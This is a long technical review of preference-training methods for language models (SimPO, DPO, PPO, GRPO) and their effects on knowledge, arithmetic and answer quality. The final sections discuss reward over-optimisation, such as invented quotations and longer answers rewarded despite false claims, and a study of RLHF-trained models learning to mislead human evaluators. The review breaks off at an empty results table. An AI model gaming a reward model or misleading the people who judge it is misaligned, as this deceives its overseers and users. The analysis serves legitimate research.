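SimPO, which has no reference model, depends heavily on averaging. Removing it lowered the score by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, leaving both models only 2–4 points above where they started. With a reference model, averaging raised the score by 5.9 points on Mistral-Base but lowered it by 5.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Chosen and rejected answers differed systematically in length in the Mistral-Base data but were similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct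 data, so there was less for averaging to correct.

The effect of the reference model is even less consistent. Among the versions with length averaging and no margin, dropping the reference model lowered the win rate by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base but raised it by 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct. SimPO beats DPO in both settings, but for different reasons. On Mistral-Base, DPO with length averaging does almost as well as SimPO, so the reference model hardly matters once the margin is tuned. On Mistral-Instruct, most of SimPO's lead comes from dropping the reference model. Sampling error in these win rates is around 1 point, so the choice of prompts does not explain the larger differences, though a second training run might have given somewhat different results.

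Summing log probabilities without a reference model fails because the model learns to write long, repetitive text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it has a high probability per token. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between answer length and average log probability on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, close to the value before preference training.

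A model with a low correlation can still write long answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral-Base model trained with SimPO wrote answers about a quarter longer than the one trained with DPO, despite its lower correlation. Longer answers usually contain more false claims, and dividing by length in the loss doesn't prevent this. CPO, which sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, produced the longest answers of the nine methods Meng and colleagues tried on Mistral-Instruct, 48% longer than SimPO's.

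Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on SimPER, and their benchmarks included knowledge questions.

| Version of SimPER | MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.8% | 32.0% | 53.6% | 62.6% |
| Without length normalisation | 25.4% | 30.1% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| With a reference model | 27.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% | 50.8% |

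Adding the reference model hardly changed the MMLU-Pro scores, though it should have raised them if it protected knowledge. It lowered the TruthfulQA scores by 10–12 points. Meng and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores of 40% and 45% for the same kind of models before preference training, so the reference model seems to have kept the models closer to their starting point, which was worse on this test. TruthfulQA measures resistance to popular misconceptions, so the drop isn't evidence that a reference model harms recall of ordinary facts.

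### What the reference model contributes in theory

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. The objective becomes

average reward + α × entropy of the model's answers

and the best model is

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

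This is the formula behind DPO without the factor π_ref(y | x). That factor carries over the starting model's knowledge, so a perfectly trained reference-free model would retain only the knowledge that the reward tests. For example, if the reward ignores a composer's birth year, the optimal model with the factor keeps the starting model's odds for each year, while the optimal model without it gives every year the same probability, right or wrong.

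No real training run gets near this. SimPO starts from the old model and changes it in small steps, so most of the old model's knowledge survives even though the loss has no term to preserve it. The derivation also does not produce the length normalisation or the margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions. The derivation therefore supports a loss without either, much like the one that did worst in Meng and colleagues' tests.

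### What limits drift in practice

Meng and colleagues give three reasons why SimPO models stay close to their starting point: the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) is small, the preference data cover many subjects and tasks, and large language models are fairly good at learning new things without forgetting old ones. They measured the KL divergence on held-out chosen answers and found it reasonably small, and smaller at higher β. But these answers came from the same kind of prompts as the training data, so the measurement doesn't show how far the model moved on other subjects. They acknowledge that, in principle, a SimPO model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

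The learning rate appears to matter most. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B, a small and fairly weak model, to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO on this task, SimPO failed at all five margins they tried, and the probabilities of the answers became extremely low. It worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got good chat results, although they later found that it made the model worse at knowledge and arithmetic. A safe learning rate for one model and task may therefore be too high for another, and without a reference model the problem does not show up in the loss.

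Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the margin helps stabilise SimPO because it plays the same role as the margin that the reference model supplies in DPO. They show that the reference model's margins stayed within a narrow range during DPO training, but they plotted batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. In their SimPO runs at the higher learning rate, larger margins made the problem worse. A fixed margin sets a target gap between the likelihoods of two answers but does not limit how far both likelihoods fall.

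Meng and colleagues added an imitation loss to SimPO when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The model recovered much of the arithmetic ability it had lost with SimPO alone, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tries a gentler anchor, which brings the reference model back in a different role. It adds the penalty

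λ × (log[(G_c + G_r) / (G_c,ref + G_r,ref)])²

In the example pair, the two values of G start at 0.37 and 0.33, a total of 0.70. If training moves them to 0.45 and 0.25, the total is unchanged and there is no penalty. If both fall by 40%, the penalty is 0.26λ. The model can therefore separate the two answers freely but can't make both much less likely without being penalised.

The results with SimPO were mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised the average change over seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense from +1.1 to +3.7 points, but lowered the length-controlled win rate by about a point. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it made almost no difference, and on OLMo-7B it improved chat but increased the benchmark loss from 0.7 to 4.8 points. The gain on Llama may not reflect better knowledge. Before training, the model scored only 43% on MMLU, far below the 67% that Meng and colleagues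 measured for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which suggests that it had trouble with the test format and that training partly fixed this.

### Online training without a reference model

If offline SimPO is stable because it uses a fixed set of answers, the same objective should be less stable when the model generates its own. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with a policy-gradient method, rewarding each summary with a reward model's score plus an entropy bonus, and compared the results with training under a KL penalty.

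With the KL penalty, training was stable for all three models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, all three soon over-optimised at that rate: their summaries scored well with the reward model but got worse. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion models were stable at a tenth of the rate, but the 2.8-billion model failed at both a tenth and a twentieth, at every bonus strength tested. The bonus wasn't the reason training was stable at the lower rate, since the 1-billion model did about as well without it.

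The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, while the entropy bonus encourages further drift towards unlikely text because it is larger for less likely answers. A summary with an average log probability of −3 gets three times the bonus of one with an average of −1. When the researchers reversed the bonus's sign, the 1-billion-parameter model became stable at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still didn't improve.

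Each configuration was run only once, on a single task, with models that were already old. The failures were large and consistent enough to be convincing for this set-up. They are weaker evidence about SimPO itself, which adds no entropy bonus to a reward and never trains the model on its own new answers.

### Vocabulary collapse

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested SimPO more directly in *ECHO*, a study of models that end up repeating one token. In their main example, they trained Llama-2-7B to rank possible decisions for a self-driving car by how much harm each would cause. The model put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but when it had to write an answer, it nearly always repeated the meaningless token "textt".

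Li and colleagues traced this to the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers it uses to compute a score for every token. Training had added almost the same shift to this state at every position, in both chosen and rejected answers. In four models that collapsed, the shift lowered the average log probability of both answers by 15 to 65 but changed the gap between them by no more than 2.7. A preference loss depends only on the gap, so the shift barely affects it. The shift also raises the scores of certain tokens, and once one of them outscores the words the model would otherwise write, the model writes that token instead. When the researchers removed half of the shift's effect on the scores while the collapsed model generated text, the share of degenerate answers fell from 100% to zero, which is strong evidence that the shift caused the collapse.

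How far a loss drives this process depends on how large a gap it requires. Li and colleagues treat a loss as satisfied when the scaled gap reaches 5, where the gradient is about 1% of its value at a gap of zero. A loss that averages over tokens therefore requires a gap of 5/β per token, plus γ/β if it has a margin γ. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, SimPO requires 2.4 per token. DPO spreads the same scaled gap over the whole answer, so with β = 0.1 and a typical answer of 182 tokens it requires only about 0.3 per token. The study's main loss, which is essentially SimPO with no margin and a β of only 0.12, requires 42 per token.

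The table shows results from training on UltraFeedback pairs. The last column gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. "SFT" marks the runs that started from a fine-tuned model.

| Loss | Starting model | Passes through the data | Gap demanded per token | Degenerate answers | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
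| Averaged, β = 0.12 | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO | Llama-2-7B | 9 | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B, SFT | 3 | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B, SFT | 9 | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B | 9 | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

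The first two rows show that a reference model doesn't prevent collapse if the loss requires a large enough gap. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO is safe because it requires only a small gap, not because it has a reference model. This is convincing for collapse onto a single token, but training can also damage answers in another way. After three passes of SimPO from Llama-2-7B, few answers were repetitive, yet many were strings of unrelated words. The same thing happened with an averaged loss at β = 10, which requires a gap of only 0.5, so a small required gap isn't enough to prevent this kind of damage. The runs with a reference model used the loss that requires the largest gap, so they don't show whether a reference model would have helped here.

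Most of these SimPO runs are harsher than normal use because they start from a model without supervised fine-tuning. The runs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B use Meng and colleagues' own checkpoint and settings. That model had improved after three passes through this smaller dataset, which are equivalent to about three-quarters of one pass through the data Meng and colleagues used. After nine passes it no longer repeated itself, but its answers were worse than the starting model's on two-thirds of the prompts. SimPO thus seems to be safe with the amount of training its developers recommend, but to leave less room for error than DPO.

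Adding an imitation loss offers some protection here too. With it, a version of the β = 0.12 loss that ranks four answers at a time won on 64% of prompts. On the driving data, however, the imitation loss left most of the displaced probability on a single token, which tended to appear after the end of the intended answer. The penalty from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* didn't prevent this either.

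These results also weaken one of the arguments for SimPO. Meng and colleagues point out that SimPO ranks more held-out pairs correctly than DPO does, and take this as a sign that it generalises better. But across 17 Llama-2 runs, Li and colleagues found that models with higher held-out ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates against the starting model (rank correlation −0.78). Most of those runs lacked supervised fine-tuning, and the relationship may be weaker in ordinary use. Still, a developer who uses ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training could easily train too long, and would do better to read some of the model's answers and test it on questions with known answers.

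## Chat gains and knowledge losses in the SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues tested their models on questions with known answers and reported the results in the appendices of their 2024 paper. The models are old and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current chat assistants. They remain useful because the same researchers trained several models with many methods and measured both chat quality and knowledge.

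### Knowledge and arithmetic before and after training

The first set of results comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests run by Hugging Face. The table shows scores on three of them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, next to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. PairRM labelled the preference pairs used for training.

| | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
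| Win rate | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

On MMLU, the SimPO model answered about 200 fewer of the 14,000 questions correctly, and the DPO model about 25 fewer. Both models did better on TruthfulQA, but that test is poor evidence of accuracy on ordinary facts. Meng and colleagues suggest that the models improved on it because the preference data contain examples that stress truthfulness.

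The biggest change is on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Solving one takes a few steps of arithmetic and hardly any knowledge of the world, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate about facts. It's a sign of general forgetting, in which training on chat damages an unrelated ability. Recall of facts could decline in the same way without affecting the GSM8K score. Papers don't always distinguish general forgetting from the loss of factual knowledge. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, assesses "knowledge forgetting" with GSM8K, the science test ARC, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Of these, only ARC depends much on learned facts.

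DPO lost slightly more on GSM8K than SimPO did, so its reference model gave no visible protection here.

SimPO's effects on the other three models were similar:

| Starting model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 60.1 → 59.2 | 40.4 → 50.7 | 28.1 → 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 60.4 → 60.5 | 66.8 → 68.4 | 40.5 → 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 64.9 → 64.0 | 45.3 → 59.5 | 46.3 → 31.5 |

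Meng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seven other methods. Across all nine, the correlation between the win rate and the GSM8K score is −0.91. CPO scored 67.4% on GSM8K but reached a win rate of only 28.9%. R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length, reached a win rate of 41.1%, but its GSM8K score fell to 43.9%. The simplest explanation is that some methods changed the model more than others, which raised the win rate and lowered the GSM8K score. The MMLU scores all stayed between 65.6% and 67.2%.

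Some of the changes in GSM8K scores may have little to do with arithmetic. On Mistral-Base, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised the score from 28.1% to 38.5%, and ORPO raised it to 42.2%. Yet UltraFeedback, the training dataset, is general chat data. RRHF, an older ranking method, cut the score to 4.8%, while MMLU fell by less than 3 points. Such large changes suggest that training also affected how often the model gave its final answer in a format the scoring program could read.

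### Another group's results on Mistral-7B

A one-point loss on MMLU is hard to interpret without a second measurement, which Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) provide in *Insights into Alignment*. In some runs, they started from what appears to be the public checkpoint that Meng and colleagues call Mistral-Base and trained it on UltraFeedback with four of the same methods. The table gives the MMLU scores.

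| | Meng and colleagues | Saeidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DPO | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| IPO | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| KTO | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| CPO | 59.4% | 59.1% |

The two groups' scores for the starting model differ by 0.8 points, as much as the average loss over the eight trained models. KTO gained 0.8 points in one study and lost 1.4 in the other. These results are evidence of a small average loss of textbook knowledge, but they can't show which method loses least.

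Supervised fine-tuning seems to have reduced knowledge more than preference optimisation did. When Saeidi and colleagues skipped it and applied the four methods to the pretrained model, MMLU scores were 2.6 to 3.5 points higher than with both stages. Skipping it also lowered MT-Bench chat ratings, from 6.8 to 4.9 for DPO and from 6.2 to 3.1 for IPO, but by only about half a point or less for KTO and CPO.

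Saeidi and colleagues also report that preference optimisation made an instruction-tuned model much more truthful. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 67.0% on TruthfulQA after KTO, 17.5 points higher than after further supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of example conversations. But Meng and colleagues measured the original Mistral-7B-Instruct at 66.8%, so KTO probably left the score about where it was, and the extra fine-tuning lowered it.

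### What a higher learning rate bought

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama models, users told them that the models did worse than the original on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. To investigate, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates and tested the resulting models with WildEval's *ZeroEval*. Its prompts include no solved examples and require written reasoning and an answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Its MMLU questions come from MMLU-Redux, a subset that people have checked for errors.

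| Learning rate | Win rate | GSM8K, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model achieved two-thirds of the largest gain in win rate, while losing 1.5 points on GSM8K and nothing on MMLU. Doubling the rate raised the win rate by another 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 and MMLU by 7.4. Better chat therefore came with almost no loss on these benchmarks up to some learning rate, and with large losses above it. With only three rates tested, that threshold could be anywhere between the two highest.

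In the notes published with their code, Meng and colleagues call the learning rate the most critical setting in preference optimisation. They warn that at 10⁻⁵, ten times the highest rate in the table, a model may write incoherent sentences or repeat itself endlessly. They recommend trying 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A developer who chose the one with the best chat score would have picked the rate that caused the knowledge losses.

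### Two MMLU results for one model

The model trained at 10⁻⁶ seems to appear elsewhere in the appendices too, with very different results. Meng and colleagues repeated their Llama experiment with pairs labelled by ArmoRM and called the result version 0.2. Both models have a win rate of 53.7%, and both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The paper doesn't identify them as the same checkpoint, but they almost certainly are. If so, the two ways of testing it gave these results:

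| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five solved examples | 67.1% | 66.5% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, zero-shot with JSON | 61.7% | 54.9% | −6.8 |
| GSM8K, five solved examples | 68.7% | 55.7% | −13.0 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot with JSON | 78.5% | 57.4% | −21.1 |

Taken separately, the first row suggests that SimPO preserved the model's knowledge, while the second suggests that it did serious harm.

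The two MMLU tests use different questions. An independent set of results, *Evaluate reward models on multi choice benchmarks*, gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct 61.66% on MMLU-Redux, which matches the zero-shot starting score. The different questions may partly explain why the starting scores differ, but they are unlikely to explain why one score fell eleven or twelve times as much as the other, since each test used the same questions before and after training.

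If the model had forgotten many facts, both scores should have fallen. The leaderboard's version of MMLU compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The model's small loss on that version is good evidence that it could still recognise nearly all the answers it had recognised before, but neither version tests unaided recall.

The answer format is a more promising explanation. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the project's documentation, warns that the version 0.2 Llama models may struggle with structured output such as JSON. If training's only effect were to make some answers unreadable, and these were marked wrong, 11% of the MMLU answers and 27% of the GSM8K answers would have to be unreadable. A higher share for GSM8K is conceivable, because mathematical working contains more symbols and line breaks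 that can spoil a JSON file. But the model also lost 13 points on the version of GSM8K that doesn't require JSON, so JSON can't fully explain the loss in arithmetic.

Meng and colleagues suggest a mismatch in chat templates as one possible cause of the losses in mathematics. A chat template marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. They also report that a later version of Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, sometimes adds the start-of-text marker twice when used with vLLM. ZeroEval runs local models with vLLM by default, so this fault could have affected the zero-shot scores.

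However, the learning-rate sweep limits how much either the format or the template can explain. The model trained at 5 × 10⁻⁷ presumably had the same template and had to write the same JSON, yet it scored about as well as the original. If the format or template lowered the score at 10⁻⁶, it was because the higher rate had made the model less able to handle them. The training did damage the model, and it seems to have mostly damaged its ability to write out correct reasoning in a required form. The collapsed models in the study by Li, Javanmardi and colleagues are a more extreme example.

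Counting the unreadable answers would show how much of the loss came from the JSON format. Asking the same questions in plain text, without answer options, would show whether recall had also declined.

### An imitation loss or a lower learning rate

Meng and colleagues tried one remedy on version 0.2, which was to add an imitation loss to SimPO.

| | Before | SimPO | SimPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
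| Win rate | 26.0% | 53.7% | 41.4% |
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7% | 55.7% | 64.1% |

The imitation loss recovered 8.4 of the 13.0 points lost on GSM8K but lowered the win rate by 12.3 points. Halving the learning rate looks like a better trade-off, since it recovered 19.6 of the 21.1 points lost on the zero-shot version and lowered the win rate by only 9.1 points. The comparison is rough because the two versions of GSM8K differ, but on these figures lowering the learning rate seems the better first step. Meng and colleagues don't report a run that combines the two changes.

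It's also unclear whether the imitation loss itself protects arithmetic. With the ArmoRM labels, three other methods that include an imitation loss (CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF) scored between 66.7% and 68.2% on GSM8K, close to the starting model. But KTO has no imitation loss and scored 66.4%, while RRHF has one and fell to 58.7%. CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and KTO all had modest win rates, between 33.9% and 38.1%, so they may have preserved arithmetic mainly by changing the model less.

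With better preference labels, chat quality improved without a loss of knowledge or arithmetic. When ArmoRM's labels replaced PairRM's, SimPO's win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, its five-example MMLU score from 65.6% to 66.5% and its GSM8K score from 50.7% to 55.7%. Meng and colleagues changed β and the margin at the same time, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. But DPO also improved on all three measures with the new labels, which makes it hard to argue that every gain in chat quality must reduce knowledge or arithmetic ability.

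Another option is to mix other data into the training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model new facts through preference pairs, in which half of the training set is general preference data. In its tests for forgetting, which used MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks, none of the preference methods lowered the average score by more than the measurement error. The paper attributes part of this stability to the general data but doesn't isolate its effect.

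However, an average over six tests can hide large changes on individual tests. Version 0.2 of the SimPO model averages 67.7% over nearly the same six tests, compared with 66.9% for the original Llama, because gains on TruthfulQA and ARC outweigh a 13-point loss on GSM8K.

### Why Gemma kept its knowledge

Meng and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-9B-it, again with prompts from UltraFeedback, answers from the model itself and labels from ArmoRM. They used the same zero-shot tests as in the Llama sweep.

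| | Win rate | GSM8K, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 87.4% | 72.7% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ | 71.0% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

The middle SimPO run produced the released model, which rose from 36th to 25th on Arena and in September 2024 ranked first there among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It lost half a point on MMLU and nothing on GSM8K. Even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which badly damaged Llama's performance, Gemma lost only 1.2 points on MMLU.

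The objective, the source of the prompts and the reward model were the same for both starting models, so they can't explain the contrast. Meng and colleagues suggest some underlying difference between the two starting models but leave the question open.

Gemma may have lost less than Llama because the same learning rate moved it less. Win rates near 50% and near 25% are hard to compare, but the Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate p into a reward gap, log[p / (1 − p)]. On that scale, Gemma's best run gained 0.92. Llama gained 0.83 at 5 × 10⁻⁷, where it lost almost nothing, and 1.19 at 10⁻⁶, where it lost a lot. Gemma may therefore have stopped short of the point at which Llama's losses began. The KL divergence of each trained model from its starting model would help test this. If Gemma at 10⁻⁶ had moved only about as far as Llama at 5 × 10⁻⁷, that would explain most of the difference in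 losses, but if it had moved as far as Llama at 10⁻⁶, Gemma would be the more robust model. Meng and colleagues plotted the divergence for Mistral-Base, but not for these models.

The test may also exaggerate the difference between Llama and Gemma. SourcePulse attributes the trouble with JSON partly to the Llama model that SimPO started from. If that model was poor at structured formats, a test that requires JSON would show a large loss in Llama and a small one in Gemma even if both had retained their knowledge equally well. The MMLU figures fit this explanation, since Llama lost 0.6 points when it only had to choose a letter, about the same as the 0.5 points the released Gemma model lost when it had to write JSON.

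Later experiments, such as the DPO runs by Huang, Li and colleagues on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, confirm that the starting model matters but don't explain this difference. The work on vocabulary collapse by Li, Javanmardi and colleagues suggests checking whether training shifted the final hidden state further in Llama than in Gemma. Both SimPO models are public, so researchers could still measure this.

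None of these tests counted the false claims in the chat answers that earned the higher win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, the released Gemma model's answers were 17% longer than the original model's, while answers from version 0.2 of the Llama model were 7% shorter than before. If the share of false claims stayed the same, Gemma's answers would contain about 17% more of them, with almost no change in its MMLU score.

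## Policy-gradient methods and rewards for pleasing answers

Unlike DPO and SimPO, policy-gradient methods train a model on its own new answers, which a reward model usually scores. This can correct false claims that the model actually makes, but it can also push the model towards the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates.

### How PPO updates a model

PPO repeats one cycle many times. The model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives each complete answer a score r. PPO credits this score to the last token and charges the KL penalty at every token:

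reward at token t = −β × [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)], plus r at the last token

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.05 in most runs. With that setting, an answer loses 1 point of reward if its log probability is 20 higher under the model being trained than under the reference model.

One score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come at any point in an answer. A token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction:

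advantage = reward from this token onwards − predicted reward

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 1.2 just before the language model names a composer's birth year, and the rest of the answer receives 1.8. The year then has an advantage of +0.6, and training makes it more likely. If dates don't affect the reward model's score, training reinforces a wrong year in an attractive answer as much as a right one.

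The update itself uses the ratio between the token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 30% gains nothing more once it reaches 36%. This limits the change from one batch but not from the whole run, since ten increases of 20% multiply a rare token's probability by about six. The KL penalty has to limit the total drift. In their default set-up, Ivison and colleagues updated the model only once per batch, when every ratio is still 1, so clipping had no effect.

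### A GRPO group of four answers

GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the others. *RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It then clips the update as PPO does and penalises KL divergence, usually through a separate term in the loss.

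Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about a composer, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. In its original form, it also divides each answer's loss by the answer's length.

| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
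|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong date | 2.0 | 300 | +1.51 | +0.0050 |
| Polished, right date | 1.6 | 150 | +0.30 | +0.0020 |
| Plain, right date | 1.2 | 100 | −0.90 | −0.0090 |
| Rambling, wrong date | 1.2 | 400 | −0.90 | −0.0023 |

The plain answer is correct, but training makes it less likely because the polished answers raised the group's average. The rambling answer got the same low score, but each of its tokens receives only a quarter of the penalty. Making a bad answer longer can therefore reduce its penalty per token. Among good answers, the bias favours short ones because training increases the probability of each of their tokens more.

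*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias, warned that it may make incorrect answers progressively longer, and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by each answer's length, so every token of the plain and rambling answers gets the same penalty. *RL in Name Only* offers some experimental support for the diagnosis. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

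Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. In GRPO, that division makes the size of the reward differences irrelevant, so scores of 4.48, 4.48, 4.47 and 4.47 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The division can help accuracy. In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, a factual error lowered the score by only 0.01 points, and GRPO would turn that into a full-sized penalty if the answers were otherwise equally good. But if the 0.01 is noise in the reward model, GRPO magnifies the noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate. However, Dr. GRPO removes only the algorithm's own bias, so training will still reward long answers if the reward model scores them higher.

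### How online training over-optimises a reward

A reward model's score is partly real quality and partly error, and choosing answers with high scores selects for both. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed across answers, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average, with half of that gain coming from quality and half from error. If the reward model is usually accurate but greatly overrates a few unusual answers, quality will account for even less of the gain.

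Offline training selects among existing answers, whereas online training repeatedly selects among new answers from a model that earlier selection has already changed. Suppose 1% of a model's answers cite an expert, and 1% of those include an invented quotation. Only one answer in 10,000 then has an invented quotation, so a dataset sampled from this model will contain hardly any. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations, online training may raise their share to half of all answers. Invented quotations will then appear in one answer in 200, often enough for the reward model to score them and for training to reinforce them. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

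When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for longer, AlpacaEval scores improved, but scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions such as a minimum length. Training for more than one pass through the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made the model collapse.

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, better reward models made little difference to average benchmark scores after PPO. The researchers first had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model. Using the 70-billion-parameter reward model this way raised the average score by 10.3 points, and using the 13-billion-parameter one raised it by 5.8. After PPO, the models trained with them differed by only 0.6 points on average. When the researchers trained the larger reward model on a broader mixture of preference data, the resulting chat model's win rate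 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.7% to 31.6%, but its score on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, fell from 58.0% to 51.5%.

### Why the model's own answers can help

Despite this risk, online training has the advantage of using answers the model would write anyway. This makes it less prone to the squeezing effect seen in DPO, which is strongest for rejected answers that the model would rarely write. If online training moves probability from one wrong birth year to another, the second year will appear in later samples and receive a score. This helps only if the reward model detects the error.

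In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on a dataset's worked solutions with fine-tuning on a model's own. Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of GSM8K problems before training. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's solutions lowered this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it instead on correct solutions it had written itself raised it to 94.6%. Both sets of solutions reached correct answers, so the loss probably came from the unfamiliar style of reasoning. The experiment didn't test recall of facts, but it suggests that some of the losses after offline training come from imitating another writer.

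### The benchmark losses in InstructGPT

The best-known losses from PPO date from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a given passage, on HellaSwag, and on translation from French to English. To limit the losses, the researchers mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, so that the objective became

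PPO objective + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This greatly reduced the losses without making labellers like the answers less. Unlike the KL penalty, which applies only to answers the model writes to the training prompts, the added term covers everything in the pretraining mixture.

None of the four tasks mainly requires a model to recall facts, although people often cite these results as evidence that preference training damages knowledge. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement in faithfulness to a document can't be credited to PPO alone, because InstructGPT also had supervised fine-tuning.

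### Did PPO teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with PPO. In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had access to the passage and three minutes to judge each argument. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one.

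For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgements of arguments like these. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
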